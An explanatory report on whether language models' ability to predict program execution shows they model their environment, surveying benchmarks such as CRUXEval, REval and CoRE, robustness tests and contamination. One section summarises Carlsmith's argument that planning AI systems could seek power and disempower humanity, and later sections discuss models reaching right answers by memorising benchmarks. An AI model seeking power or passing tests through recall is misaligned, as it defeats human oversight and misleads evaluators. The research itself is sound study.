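# Program-execution prediction as evidence that language models model their environment

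## What it means to model an environment, and why program execution is used to test it

Program-execution prediction means working out what a computer program will do without running it. Programmers do this when they read code, by following the lines in order and keeping track of what each variable holds. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, can often do it too. They learn to continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and much of that text is code. Many can give the right output for a short program and an input, and some can also write out how the variables change line by line. Meta trained its Code World Model (CWM), released in September 2025, specifically to do this.

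The ability to predict program execution bears on a broader question, which is whether a language model has something like a working model of its environment that it could use to predict what an action would do. In *Code World Model*, a talk about Meta's system, Kahn (2025) treats code as a constrained setting for studying this question. The answer depends on what "state", "model" and "plan" mean, and researchers use at least "model" in more than one sense.

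### Program state and execution traces

A program's state at any moment of its run is the values of its variables and the place it has reached in its code. An execution trace records each line the program runs and the program state after that line. Output prediction is the smaller task of stating what the program returns for a given input, without running it or necessarily giving any of the steps.

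A short Python function illustrates the difference. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) uses it, without the # comments, as the worked example in a prompt.

```python
def f(a, b):            # takes two whole numbers
    y = a               # starting value
    for i in range(b):  # makes b passes
        y += y * i      # updates the running value
    return y            # hands back the result
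```

Here `range(b)` makes the loop variable i count from 0 to b − 1, and `y += y * i` adds y times i to y. The call f(1, 3) sets a to 1 and b to 3, and neither changes. The loop runs three times.

| Line the program runs | y after it | i after it | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y = a` | 1 | none yet | y takes the value of a |
| `for i in range(b)` | 1 | 0 | first pass begins |
| `y += y * i` | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 |
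| `for i in range(b)` | 1 | 1 | second pass begins |
| `y += y * i` | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
| `for i in range(b)` | 2 | 2 | third pass begins |
| `y += y * i` | 6 | 2 | 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 |
| `for i in range(b)` | 6 | 2 | no numbers left, so the loop ends |
| `return y` | 6 | 2 | the function returns 6 |

The second and third rows hold identical values but mark different places in the code. After the second row the program is about to do the multiplication, and after the third it is about to go back to the top of the loop. The variables alone don't determine what comes next, so the program state has to include both their values and the place in the code. *Show Your Work* (2021), an early study of language models that write out their intermediate steps, used prompts with traces in much this form, alternating a line of code with the values of the variables.

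A reader can also get 6 without tracing the loop. Adding y × i to y multiplies it by 1 + i, so the loop multiplies a by 1, then by 2, and so on up to b. This means f(a, b) = a × b!, and f(1, 3) = 3! = 6. A reader who mistakes the loop for a running sum also gets 6, from 1 + 2 + 3, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the reader traced the loop, recognized the factorial, or misread the code. The call f(1, 4) would expose the misreading, because the function returns 24 and the sum is 10.

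### World models and planning

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) cite this idea as background to the current debate in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Reinforcement learning, the field that studies systems which learn from rewards, has a more exact definition. In lecture slides for a University of Alberta course, Machado defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Such a model predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. In this report, a world model is the same thing without the reward, which means whatever in a system predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action.

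In symbols, ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ), where M is called a transition function, sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action, and the hat marks a prediction. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) applies this definition to environments whose next state a model can describe in text, such as webpages, terminals and code repositories. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) applies it to program execution, where the action is the statement that runs and the state is the values of the variables plus the position in the code. For example, on the third pass through the loop in f(1, 3), the state is y = 2, i = 2 and the action is `y += y * i`, so a correct transition function gives y = 6. A model that writes a full trace applies this function repeatedly, using each predicted state to predict the next, so one early error can make all the later states wrong.

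"Action" is a slightly strained word here, because the program and its current state determine which line runs next, and nobody chooses `y += y * i`. An agent has to choose among several possible actions, and it can use planning to do so. Machado defines planning broadly, as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The kind relevant to an agent while it is acting is narrower. The agent predicts the results of several possible actions, compares them, and chooses on that basis.

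Suppose the loop in f is meant to add each i to y, so that a test expects f(1, 3) to return 4. An agent is considering two repairs. Replacing `y += y * i` with `y += i` gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 4, while keeping that line and shortening the loop to `range(b - 1)` gives 2. An agent that works this out in advance and makes the first edit has planned. An agent that shortens the loop, runs the test, sees a 2 and tries something else ends up with the same repair, but it learned the result from the test instead of predicting it. Kahn describes this as a contrast between imagined and real feedback, and proposes that imagined feedback lets an agent explore alternatives with fewer real interactions. Li, Wang and colleagues call the planning pattern "propose–simulate–score". They also describe many current agents as largely reactive, such as a coding agent that may patch a file without simulating what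 the change does when the program runs.

### Why researchers turn to code

Computer scientists can write the exact rules of a programming language as a formal semantics, which defines how each kind of statement changes the program state. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for assignment. Once the right-hand side has been reduced to a value v, the statement x = v changes the state σ to σ[x ↦ v], which is σ with x now holding v. Running a program means applying such rules until nothing remains to run. In the paper's formal definition, running a program from a starting state yields the final state and the trace that led to it.

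In most environments that language models meet, predictions can't be checked as exactly as they can in a program. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that textual states are open-ended and ambiguous, and that a prediction about them rarely has a single right answer. A customer might reply to an email in many plausible ways, whereas y can only be 6 after the third pass through the loop.

A researcher can also get the correct answer by running the program. The interpreter (the software that executes the code) supplies every intermediate value as well as the final one, so no human has to label anything. This makes it easy to test a model on programs that cannot have been in its training data. Thimmaiah and colleagues, for instance, generated some of their test programs with a fuzzer, a tool that assembles valid programs at random. They could also change the language's rules, so that "+" meant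 subtraction, and check whether a model's predictions changed to match.

Programs can be hard to predict even though they follow exact rules. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and Kahn acknowledges that a learned model does not remove that limit. Programs that read the clock or wait on a network also depend on things outside their source code.

Program execution also has practical relevance because coding agents already act in this environment. These agents are language models that repeatedly read files, edit code, run commands and see the results. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the agents have access to a filesystem, a command shell and Python. The agent that generated training data for CWM could create, edit and view files and run shell commands. Kahn describes such an agent in the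 same terms as a program, with the current environment as the state, a command as the action, and the environment after the command as the result. Earlier research looked for board positions inside a network that had learned the game Othello, which was a clean test but had little practical importance, whereas people now hand software engineering work over to agents.

The parallel between programs and agents is loose, though. The state of f(1, 3) consists of four variables and a position in the program, while a coding agent's environment may include thousands of files, installed packages and running processes. One command to run a test suite can execute millions of lines of code. A model could trace f without error and still be poor at predicting what a change to a configuration file will break.

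### Three claims that are easy to run together

When a language model answers that f(1, 3) returns 6, one might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. The prediction claim is that the model predicts execution correctly. The representation claim is that it does so using an internal program state, something in its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) that tracks y and i as the program would change them. The use claim is that an agent uses such a state to choose its actions.

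Comparing a model's answers with the interpreter's is enough to test the prediction claim, but it shows little about how the model got them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The program is never wrong, but they think it unhelpful to credit it with a model of the game. A language model can do the same on a smaller scale by memorising. The assertion that f(1, 3) equals 6 has been in a public report since September 2025, so a model that trained on that report could repeat the answer without tracking anything. It would then have no particular reason to answer correctly that f(2, 3) equals 12.

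Testing the representation claim requires looking inside the network, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define what to look for. They split the network's computation into two stages, one that turns the input into internal activations Z and one that turns Z into the output. Z contains a world model if some simple function g, for example a linear one, maps Z onto a simplified description of the state of the world. For f, that description could be the current value of y. In practice g is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. g must be simple because a complicated enough function could read the program text out of Z and compute y itself, and researchers would then learn nothing about the network from its success. For the same reason, they call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function can get the description straight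 from the input.

Their definition of "world model" requires only a map of the current state, not the transition function above. They leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could meet their definition by encoding y = 2 correctly at one step, even if it couldn't work out what y becomes at the next.

A model may also represent a state without using it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose activations have two parts, with the world model in one part and the network's second stage reading only the other. A probe would find the world model even though the output never depended on it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes more generally between the availability of information, which probing measures, and its causal use.

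*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) measured a case of this kind. Small language models were given a prompt that assigned a word to each of two keys, followed by filler and a request for the first key's word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, often named the wrong word. On those failed trials, a linear probe on the model's final layer still recovered the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The task tests recall, not program execution, the prompt contained the right word, and the paper limits its claim to synthetic tasks of this sort. Still, this is a clear case of a model encoding a value but failing to act on it. It also shows that the three claims do not form a strict order, since the information was present but the prediction was wrong.

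A coding agent might rely on an internal value of y when someone asks what f returns, but repair f by writing whichever edit most resembles the fixes in its training data. To find out whether the agent also uses that value to choose the repair, researchers have to intervene on it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe an older experiment that used this method. A network that had learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. The matching test for a coding agent would alter its internal record of y and see whether it picks a different edit. Good planning does not by itself establish the use claim either, because an agent without any such internal record can still choose by predicted consequences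 if it consults a separate simulator.

### Why the question matters to arguments about risk

Some of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic assume systems that plan with models of the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, calls this property agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans "in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world". The report's argument has six premises, each conditional on those before it. They are that by 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build systems that combine agentic planning with advanced capabilities and with strategic awareness, meaning that their models represent what gaining power over people would bring about; (2) there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) it will be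 much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in this way and do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars; (5) the problem will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) that outcome will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it above 10% in May 2022. Later premises also depend on agentic planning, because the reason to expect systems to seek power is that power helps with many objectives, which applies only to systems that choose actions for their consequences.

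Of the three claims, the use claim is closest to this condition. On Carlsmith's account, a system that generates plans qualifies only if it does so in order to select outputs that promote its objectives. Carlsmith does not require a particular algorithm or form of representation. The system only has to do something close enough to planning with a model that this description predicts its behaviour, so whether findings about code meet the condition depends partly on how loosely "close enough" is interpreted. Strategic awareness requires more. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as an agentic planner but denies it strategic awareness because its models cover only the game board. A model of the variables in a Python function is similarly narrow.

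## Benchmarks that ask models to predict outputs and intermediate values

CRUXEval is the best-known benchmark for output prediction. Its top score rose from about 82% in early 2024 to 99% by 2026. Other benchmarks also test whether models can predict what happens partway through a run, such as what a variable holds after the fifth pass through a loop. Models get many more of those questions wrong, including on programs whose outputs they predict correctly.

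### How CRUXEval works

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, wanted programs that a good programmer could work through mentally in about a minute. They had Meta's 34-billion-parameter Code Llama write the candidates. Each prompt named one of 69 operations from Python's standard library, such as padding a string with zeros, and asked for a function that used it and five inputs to try. They ran the resulting 102,000 functions to get the outputs, and discarded any that imported other code, behaved randomly, used decimal fractions, needed arithmetic on two large numbers, or took more than two seconds to run. From the rest they drew 800 at random. Each has 3 to 13 lines and comes with one input and its output. A different draw of 800 would typically move a model's score by about 1.5 percentage points, so smaller gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

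The benchmark has two halves. CRUXEval-O supplies the function and the input and asks for the output. CRUXEval-I supplies the function and the output and asks for an input that would produce it. One item uses this function:

```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

`rstrip("a")` removes any a's from the end of a string. The output question is what f("xxxxaaee") returns. That string ends in e, so the first line removes nothing, the second removes both e's, and the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be correct if the two lines ran in the opposite order.

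In the input question, the model must find a string that makes f return "xxxxaa". GPT-4 correctly answered "xxxxaae". Adding more e's to the end would also work, and Gu and colleagues accept any input that makes f return the right output when they run it.

### Why predicting inputs is a different test

Many inputs can lead to the same output, so a model asked to predict an input can choose one that makes the program easy to trace. For example, if a function uses a loop to multiply a by b!, then f(6, 0) is a correct input for the output 6, and the program never enters the loop because b = 0. For other functions, predicting an input is harder than running the code forwards, because the model has to work out what values each line could have started from.

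Gu and colleagues think input prediction needs a higher-level understanding of what a function does, while output prediction only needs the model to follow the steps. GPT-4's results fit this view. Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason in writing before answering, raised its output score from 63% to 82% but its input score only from 67% to 75%.

The two scores tended to be correlated across the models they tested, but a model may not succeed at both tasks on the same program, and GPT-4 didn't in the example above. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 445 pairs of questions, 298 of them about CRUXEval functions. One question in each pair asks which lines run on a given input, and the other asks for a changed input that would make the program take a branch it had missed. Models that did well on one kind of question often failed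 to get both halves of a pair right, so neither kind of score can substitute for the other.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4 with written reasoning was the best of the twenty models Gu and colleagues tested. On a single attempt, it correctly predicted 74.8% of inputs and 81.9% of outputs. Code Llama 34B, which wrote the functions, scored 50% and 46%.

Models that were good at writing code were not always good at predicting what code would do. The usual test of code writing was HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which the model must write a function from a description. WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama 34B with further training on data from OpenAI's models, scored 73.2% on HumanEval against Code Llama's 53.7%, but did not do significantly better on CRUXEval. Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, beat most of the larger models on HumanEval but came near the bottom on CRUXEval. Among models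 without this kind of extra training, those that were better at writing code also tended to be better at predicting what it would do.

GPT-4's mistakes were also consistent. When it wrote out its reasoning, it got 54 of the output questions wrong on all ten attempts. One of these functions returns "Half Life" for numbers between 0 and 1000, except 6174, and "Not found" for everything else. GPT-4 answered "Half Life" for 6173, which is outside that range. Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 similar examples, half of which used the benchmark's own functions with different inputs. Its accuracy rose but levelled off below 70%.

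Those results are out of date. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested newer models on 684 of the 800 functions. GPT-5.2 got 99.12% of the outputs right, Gemini 3 Pro 99.10%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano 96.78%. The best models now score too close to 100% for CRUXEval-O to separate them, and newer benchmarks use longer programs or have models predict more than the output.

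### How a right output can hide wrong steps

As the call f(1, 3) showed, a right output can come from recognising a function or from misreading it. A model can also guess between True and False, or make a mistake about a value that never reaches the output. The following loop, a lightly shortened version of one from HumanEval, shows how little the output can reveal:

```python
largest = 1
for j in range(2, n + 1):
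    if n % j == 0 and is_prime(j):
        largest = max(largest, j)
return largest
```

One test program finds the largest prime factor of n. For n = 15 it returns 5, which anyone who can factor 15 could predict from the function's name. It is harder to predict which line runs immediately after `largest = max(largest, j)`. The program reaches that line only when j is 3 or 5, and the loop continues until j reaches 15, so the `for` line runs next. GPT-3.5-Turbo and an instruction-tuned Code Llama 34B both incorrectly chose `return largest`.

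*Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced REval, which tests whether a model can predict four things about a program run on a given input: whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has after that line, which line runs next, and what the program outputs. GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the fifteen models tested, got 88.4%, 71.4%, 57.7% and 82.6% of these right, in that order. The averages for all fifteen were 61.0%, 35.6%, 19.4% and 61.8%. The first task has a yes-or-no answer, so an average of 61.0% is not far above chance.

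REval also has a consistency score, based on the idea that answering each question in this order requires the knowledge needed for the one before it. A model gets full credit on a problem for answering all four correctly, half for only the first three, a quarter for only the first two, and an eighth for only the first. Any other pattern, such as a right output after a wrong value, scores zero. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5 out of 100, and the average across models was 10.3.

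This puts an upper limit on how often GPT-4-Turbo got both the output and the steps right. It got 82.6% of outputs right, but it can't have answered all four questions correctly on more than 42.5% of problems. So roughly half or more of its correct outputs came with at least one wrong answer about the steps. The estimate is rough because the output figure counts each program and input once, however many of its lines REval asks about. The ordering is also debatable, because a model can know which line runs next without knowing any values. For example, the `for` line always runs after `largest = 1`.

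*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) puts similar questions to newer models. It uses 60 programming problems, with an average of 4.3 different solutions per problem, collected from seven language models. Language models used recorded execution traces to write 243 questions about intermediate values, and human experts checked the questions. A typical question asks what a running total holds just after the program breaks out of a loop.

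In the table below, a problem counts toward the output score only if the model predicts the right output for every program that solves it, on every test input. CoRE's combined score multiplies each problem's output result (1 or 0) by the share of its intermediate questions that the model got right, then averages over problems. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the combined score divided by the output score. This gives the model's accuracy on intermediate questions for only the problems where it got every output right.

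| Model | Direct answer: all outputs right | Direct answer: intermediate values right | Written reasoning: all outputs right | Written reasoning: intermediate values right | Written reasoning: intermediate values right where all outputs were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 88% | 65% | 63% |
| o3 | 84% | 10% | 82% | 68% | 66% |
| Claude 4.5 | 66% | 62% | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 68% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
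| Gemini 2.5 | 42% | 28% | 52% | 65% | 64% |

When GPT-5 reasoned in writing, it got about 37% of the intermediate questions wrong on problems where it got every output right. When it answered directly, it got about 81% wrong on such problems, and it never answered all of a problem's intermediate questions correctly. Gao and colleagues call this pattern "superficial execution", meaning that the model reaches the right output without correctly working out the states in between.

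Some odd numbers in the results make that reading uncertain. When answering directly, the older Claude 3.7 got every output right on only 12% of problems, but it answered 62% of the intermediate questions correctly, more than three times GPT-5's rate. It's hard to see why a model so much weaker at outputs would be so much better at intermediate steps, unless the prompt or answer format affected the results. The strict percentages are also all multiples of 1/91, which doesn't fit the 60 problems the paper describes.

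When they reasoned in writing, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on questions about intermediate values, regardless of how well they predicted outputs. Each model in the table also did about equally well on these questions whether or not it got all the outputs right. If the models predicted outputs by tracing values, they should answer the value questions better when they get all the outputs right. They may predict many outputs some other way, but it's also possible that about a third of the questions are ambiguous, or hard for reasons that have little to do with predicting the output.

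Asking separately has a further problem, because a wrong answer about a variable doesn't show what value the model relied on when it predicted the output. An alternative is to examine the simulation a model writes out before its answer. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* proposes such a test, called CES. It checks whether the simulated run follows sensible execution logic, even where the values are wrong, to rule out "suspiciously correct" outputs.

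### Longer runs

The most recent test, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026), uses longer programs and newer models. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contest problems. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the final output, one for an input that gives a short run and one for an input that gives a longer run. The other two ask for the values of several variables in the longer run, one at a set point inside a loop and one just after the loop ends. In one case, the loop repeats 5 times in the short run and 1,002 times in the long run, and the model has to give three exact values after 501 passes. The models could not run code or use other tools.

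| Model, with high reasoning effort | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

These figures also give a minimum for how often a model got the output right but the values wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol got the long run's output right in 308 of the 400 cases but the values after the loop right in only 254. It therefore got those values wrong in at least 54 (18%) of the 308 cases where its output was right. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the minimum is 44%. The true shares could be higher, since the models may have got the values right in some cases where they got the output wrong.

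Part of the gap comes from the question format. A model must get every requested variable exactly right for its answer to count, and the program text includes extra code that stops the run at the chosen point. Length alone doesn't explain the drop from short runs to long ones, because a different input can also change which branches run, how large the numbers get and how long the answer is. Both runs in each pair use the same program, however. Across 2,397 matched comparisons in Python, switching from the short run to the long one turned 528 right answers wrong and 147 wrong answers right.

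### Other languages and real repositories

CRUXEval covers only Python. *CRUXEval-X* (2024) extends it to 19 programming languages by automatically translating each function, testing the translation, and repairing it if it fails. The extended benchmark has about 19,000 test cases. According to the summary in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores in different languages correlate strongly, but models trained mainly on Python often generalize poorly to the others.

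Code from working software is harder still to predict, even in small pieces. For *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the tests of 744 Python, C and Java projects and recorded the values at each statement. Given the input to a single Python statement, none of the models they tested predicted the result correctly more than half the time. The models did worst on arithmetic and calls to library functions. They predicted how many times a loop runs more accurately than the values in it, possibly because code such as `range(100)` contains the count. The best model tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

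*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on program runs that pass through several files. It takes the tests that come with Python repositories, hides the expected value in each, and asks models to fill it in. Even when the prompt contained all the relevant files, the best result was 69.1%, from DeepSeek-R1. That model was released in early 2025, so the result again leaves open how well the latest models would do.

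### What a high score supports

A score of 99% on CRUXEval-O is good evidence that a model can predict the outputs of short, self-contained Python functions. The answers are exact strings, lists and numbers, so guessing rarely works. The evidence is weaker because the questions and answers have been public since January 2024. When Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs, GPT-5.2's score fell by about 20 points and Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall, so two models with the same original score can differ in how well they handle changed inputs.

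The score also doesn't carry over to code that CRUXEval's filters were designed to exclude. Chen, Bucur and colleagues included 30 cases built on one routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about the routine, and the other models got none right.

Accuracy alone can't settle whether models represent a program's state. The pattern of errors might help, because a model that updates the variables step by step should fail more often as runs get longer and involve more data. Chen, Bucur and colleagues looked for this pattern in their Python results. After controlling for the model and the type of question, they found no clear sign that the total amount of data a program handled over its run added to the errors. But that measure is closely correlated with run length, and they don't treat the result as showing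 which method the models use.

Written reasoning also makes the scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of all the questions right with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort. A model that writes "y = 2" before working out the next line can read that value back from its own text. It then has to compute only one step at a time, because the text holds most of the program state. A high score obtained this way doesn't show that the model could track the whole state in its activations.

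Questions about intermediate values don't settle this either, because each answer is just another output. In the factorial loop, y after the k-th pass is a × k!, so a model could give every intermediate value from a formula without ever updating y. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacked the right value internally, as the recall experiment by Karim and colleagues showed. These benchmarks can't test the use claim, because they never require a model to choose an action.

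## Whether predictions survive changed inputs, names and language rules

A model that works through a program line by line should handle inputs it has never seen, and renaming the variables shouldn't change its answers. If a model instead recalls answers from its training data, it should do well on the original questions and worse once they change. Researchers use this difference to investigate high scores such as GPT-5.2's 99% on CRUXEval-O.

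For example, the version of the factorial function f below has new names and a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop, but it returns the same outputs.

```python
def load(path, name):
    key = path
    item = 0
    while item < name:
        key += key * item
        item += 1
    return key
```

A model that traces this code will find that load(1, 3) returns 6 and load(2, 4) returns 48. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) distinguishes changes that keep a program's behaviour the same, such as renaming, from changes that slightly alter it, such as a different constant or loop boundary.

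These tests are only limited evidence of whether a model simulates a program. A model that passes can't just be repeating stored answers, but it may be using a shortcut such as the factorial formula. Failure doesn't rule out simulation, because a model that traces code imperfectly could make more mistakes when the names are confusing.

### New inputs to the same functions

Spiess and colleagues ran the fullest set of these tests on CRUXEval-O. They changed each function's input but kept its type, for example by replacing a string with another string, and ran the function to get the correct output. They kept the 684 functions that ran normally on ten different altered inputs.

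In separate tests, they changed the code and kept the inputs the same. One test replaced the names with common ones from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the function. Another rewrote the code without changing what it does, for example by swapping operands, converting between `for` and `while` loops, or inserting code that has no effect. They tested three commercial models and eleven open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. Five of the 14 are shown here.

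| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | All ten altered inputs right | Renamed variables | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% | 66.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 47.2% | 47.8% | 21.1% | 47.0% | 45.7% |

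The last two columns come from a separate comparison, in which these models' scores on the unaltered code were within two points of those in the first column.

GPT-5.2 was the only one of the 14 models to do much worse on new inputs. The open-weight models' scores fell by 1.1 points on average, and none fell by more than 3, though most of these models had much lower scores to begin with.

### Getting every input right

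The fourth column of the table shows what Spiess and colleagues call program-level strict robustness, the share of functions for which a model gets all ten altered inputs right. They argue that it is better evidence of understanding than average accuracy, because someone who understands a function should be able to predict its output for any input. GPT-5.2 scored 56.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.2%.

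A low strict score can come from a few errors in each of many functions or many errors in each of a few. If GPT-5.2's errors were independent, with the same 79.6% chance of a correct answer on every altered input, it would get all ten right for 0.796¹⁰, or about 10%, of the functions. It got all ten right for 56.1%, so its errors must cluster in particular functions. In the other 43.9%, it missed an average of 4.6 inputs out of ten. Spiess and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it uses only their published scores.

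GPT-5.2 was right every time on more than half of the functions, and only slightly more than half the time on the rest. A model that could only repeat the original answers would get the altered inputs wrong, except in the few cases where the output stayed the same. GPT-5.2 must therefore have been able to work out outputs for new inputs, at least for most functions.

Spiess and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with the number of decisions in a run, counting each loop check and each condition. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 58.5% for runs with at most one decision and 33.7% for runs with more than 27. We would expect this decline if models trace code step by step and sometimes make mistakes, but the longer runs also came from different and perhaps harder functions. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model whose accuracy did not decline as decisions increased.

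### Inputs that crash the program

Some altered inputs made a function stop with an exception, Python's term for a runtime error. For instance, asking for item 4 of a three-item list raises an IndexError. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of these cases and tested the three commercial models on them with CRUXEval's original prompt. GPT-5.2 named the right exception only 14.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 72.0% for GPT-5 Nano.

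The prompt caused most of the problem. It tells the model to fill in the value that the function returns, and both of its examples return normally. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction to report exceptions and an example of one, GPT-5.2's score rose to 80.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 98.2%. Also telling the models to track the type of every variable raised GPT-5.2's score to 81.3%. GPT-5.2's first score therefore reflects how literally it followed the prompt more than whether it could predict a crash.

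### Whether GPT-5.2 recalled the benchmark

Spiess and colleagues then tried the longer prompt on inputs that run normally. The change made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 Nano, but GPT-5.2's score on the same functions with their original inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%. Its score on the altered inputs was 76.0%, so the earlier 20-point gap between original and altered inputs had disappeared.

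Four different changes gave GPT-5.2 similar scores: 79.6% with new inputs, 75.8% with new names, 76.4% with rewritten code and 76.2% with a new prompt. It seems that GPT-5.2 could work out between three quarters and four fifths of the outputs under the study's conditions, and got nearly all the rest through something tied to the exact wording of the original test. Recall is the obvious candidate, since the model page OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* lists a knowledge cutoff of August 31, 2025, more than a year and a half after CRUXEval came out.

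The altered inputs don't seem to have been harder than the originals. Harder inputs should also have hurt other models, including those that answer without reasoning first, but Qwen2.5 14B Instruct did slightly better on the altered ones. The longer prompt did lead GPT-5.2 to predict exceptions that never happened, but only in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, which is too few to explain a 23-point fall.

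Recall doesn't fit the results perfectly either. GPT-5.2 would have to recall the answers to almost every original question it couldn't work out, yet fail to do so when only the instructions around a function changed. The same pattern would appear if the run with the original prompt and inputs had differed from the others in some unnoticed setting. Repeating that run with a trivial change to the prompt, such as a different example, would help to separate the two explanations, as would counting how many of GPT-5.2's wrong answers on new inputs were the right answers for the old ones.

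### Reasoning settings

GPT-5.2 also did worse on new inputs than GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model from the same company. Spiess and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have compressed Nano in a way that made it less prone to overfitting. A simpler explanation is the models' default settings. They used the defaults for all three commercial models, reasoning that developers often do too.

GPT-5.2 probably had to answer straight away, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano could work through each function first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the model's default reasoning effort as "none", and CRUXEval's prompt included an instruction to the models not to write anything beyond the answer. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives "high" as the default for Gemini 3 Pro. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* gives "medium" as the default for OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1, which would include GPT-5 Nano.

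This means the gap between 79.6% and 99.4% is poor evidence that Gemini 3 Pro understands code better than GPT-5.2. A fair comparison would enable reasoning for both models. But the default setting doesn't explain GPT-5.2's fall from 99.1%, because it was presumably the same for the original inputs. If anything, it makes it more likely that GPT-5.2 recalled some of the original answers. GPT-4 got 63% of CRUXEval-O right when it answered directly, and a score of 99% under the same restriction would be remarkable unless the model had memorized some answers.

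The setting also affects how well the scores support the representation claim. Gemini 3 Pro could keep the program state in its written reasoning. If GPT-5.2 answered directly, any program state it used must have been in its activations. In that case, its 79.6% on new inputs may be better evidence of internal computation than Gemini 3 Pro's 99.4%, though it still doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 tracked the variables or used shortcuts.

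### Benchmark contamination

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI has documented it for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a coding agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could, for some tasks, reproduce the original human fix or quote specific details of the problem statement verbatim. It also reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. The Decoder, a technology news site, names GPT-5.2 among the models that reproduced fixes from memory.

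This makes it more plausible that GPT-5.2 had also memorised CRUXEval, but the two benchmarks could have entered its training data in different ways. SWE-bench Verified uses public code repositories that many companies train on anyway. A language model wrote CRUXEval's functions for the benchmark, so GPT-5.2 would have had to see copies of the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro may also have seen copies, since its knowledge cutoff is January 2025, a year after CRUXEval's release, but its results on new inputs show that it could do well without them.

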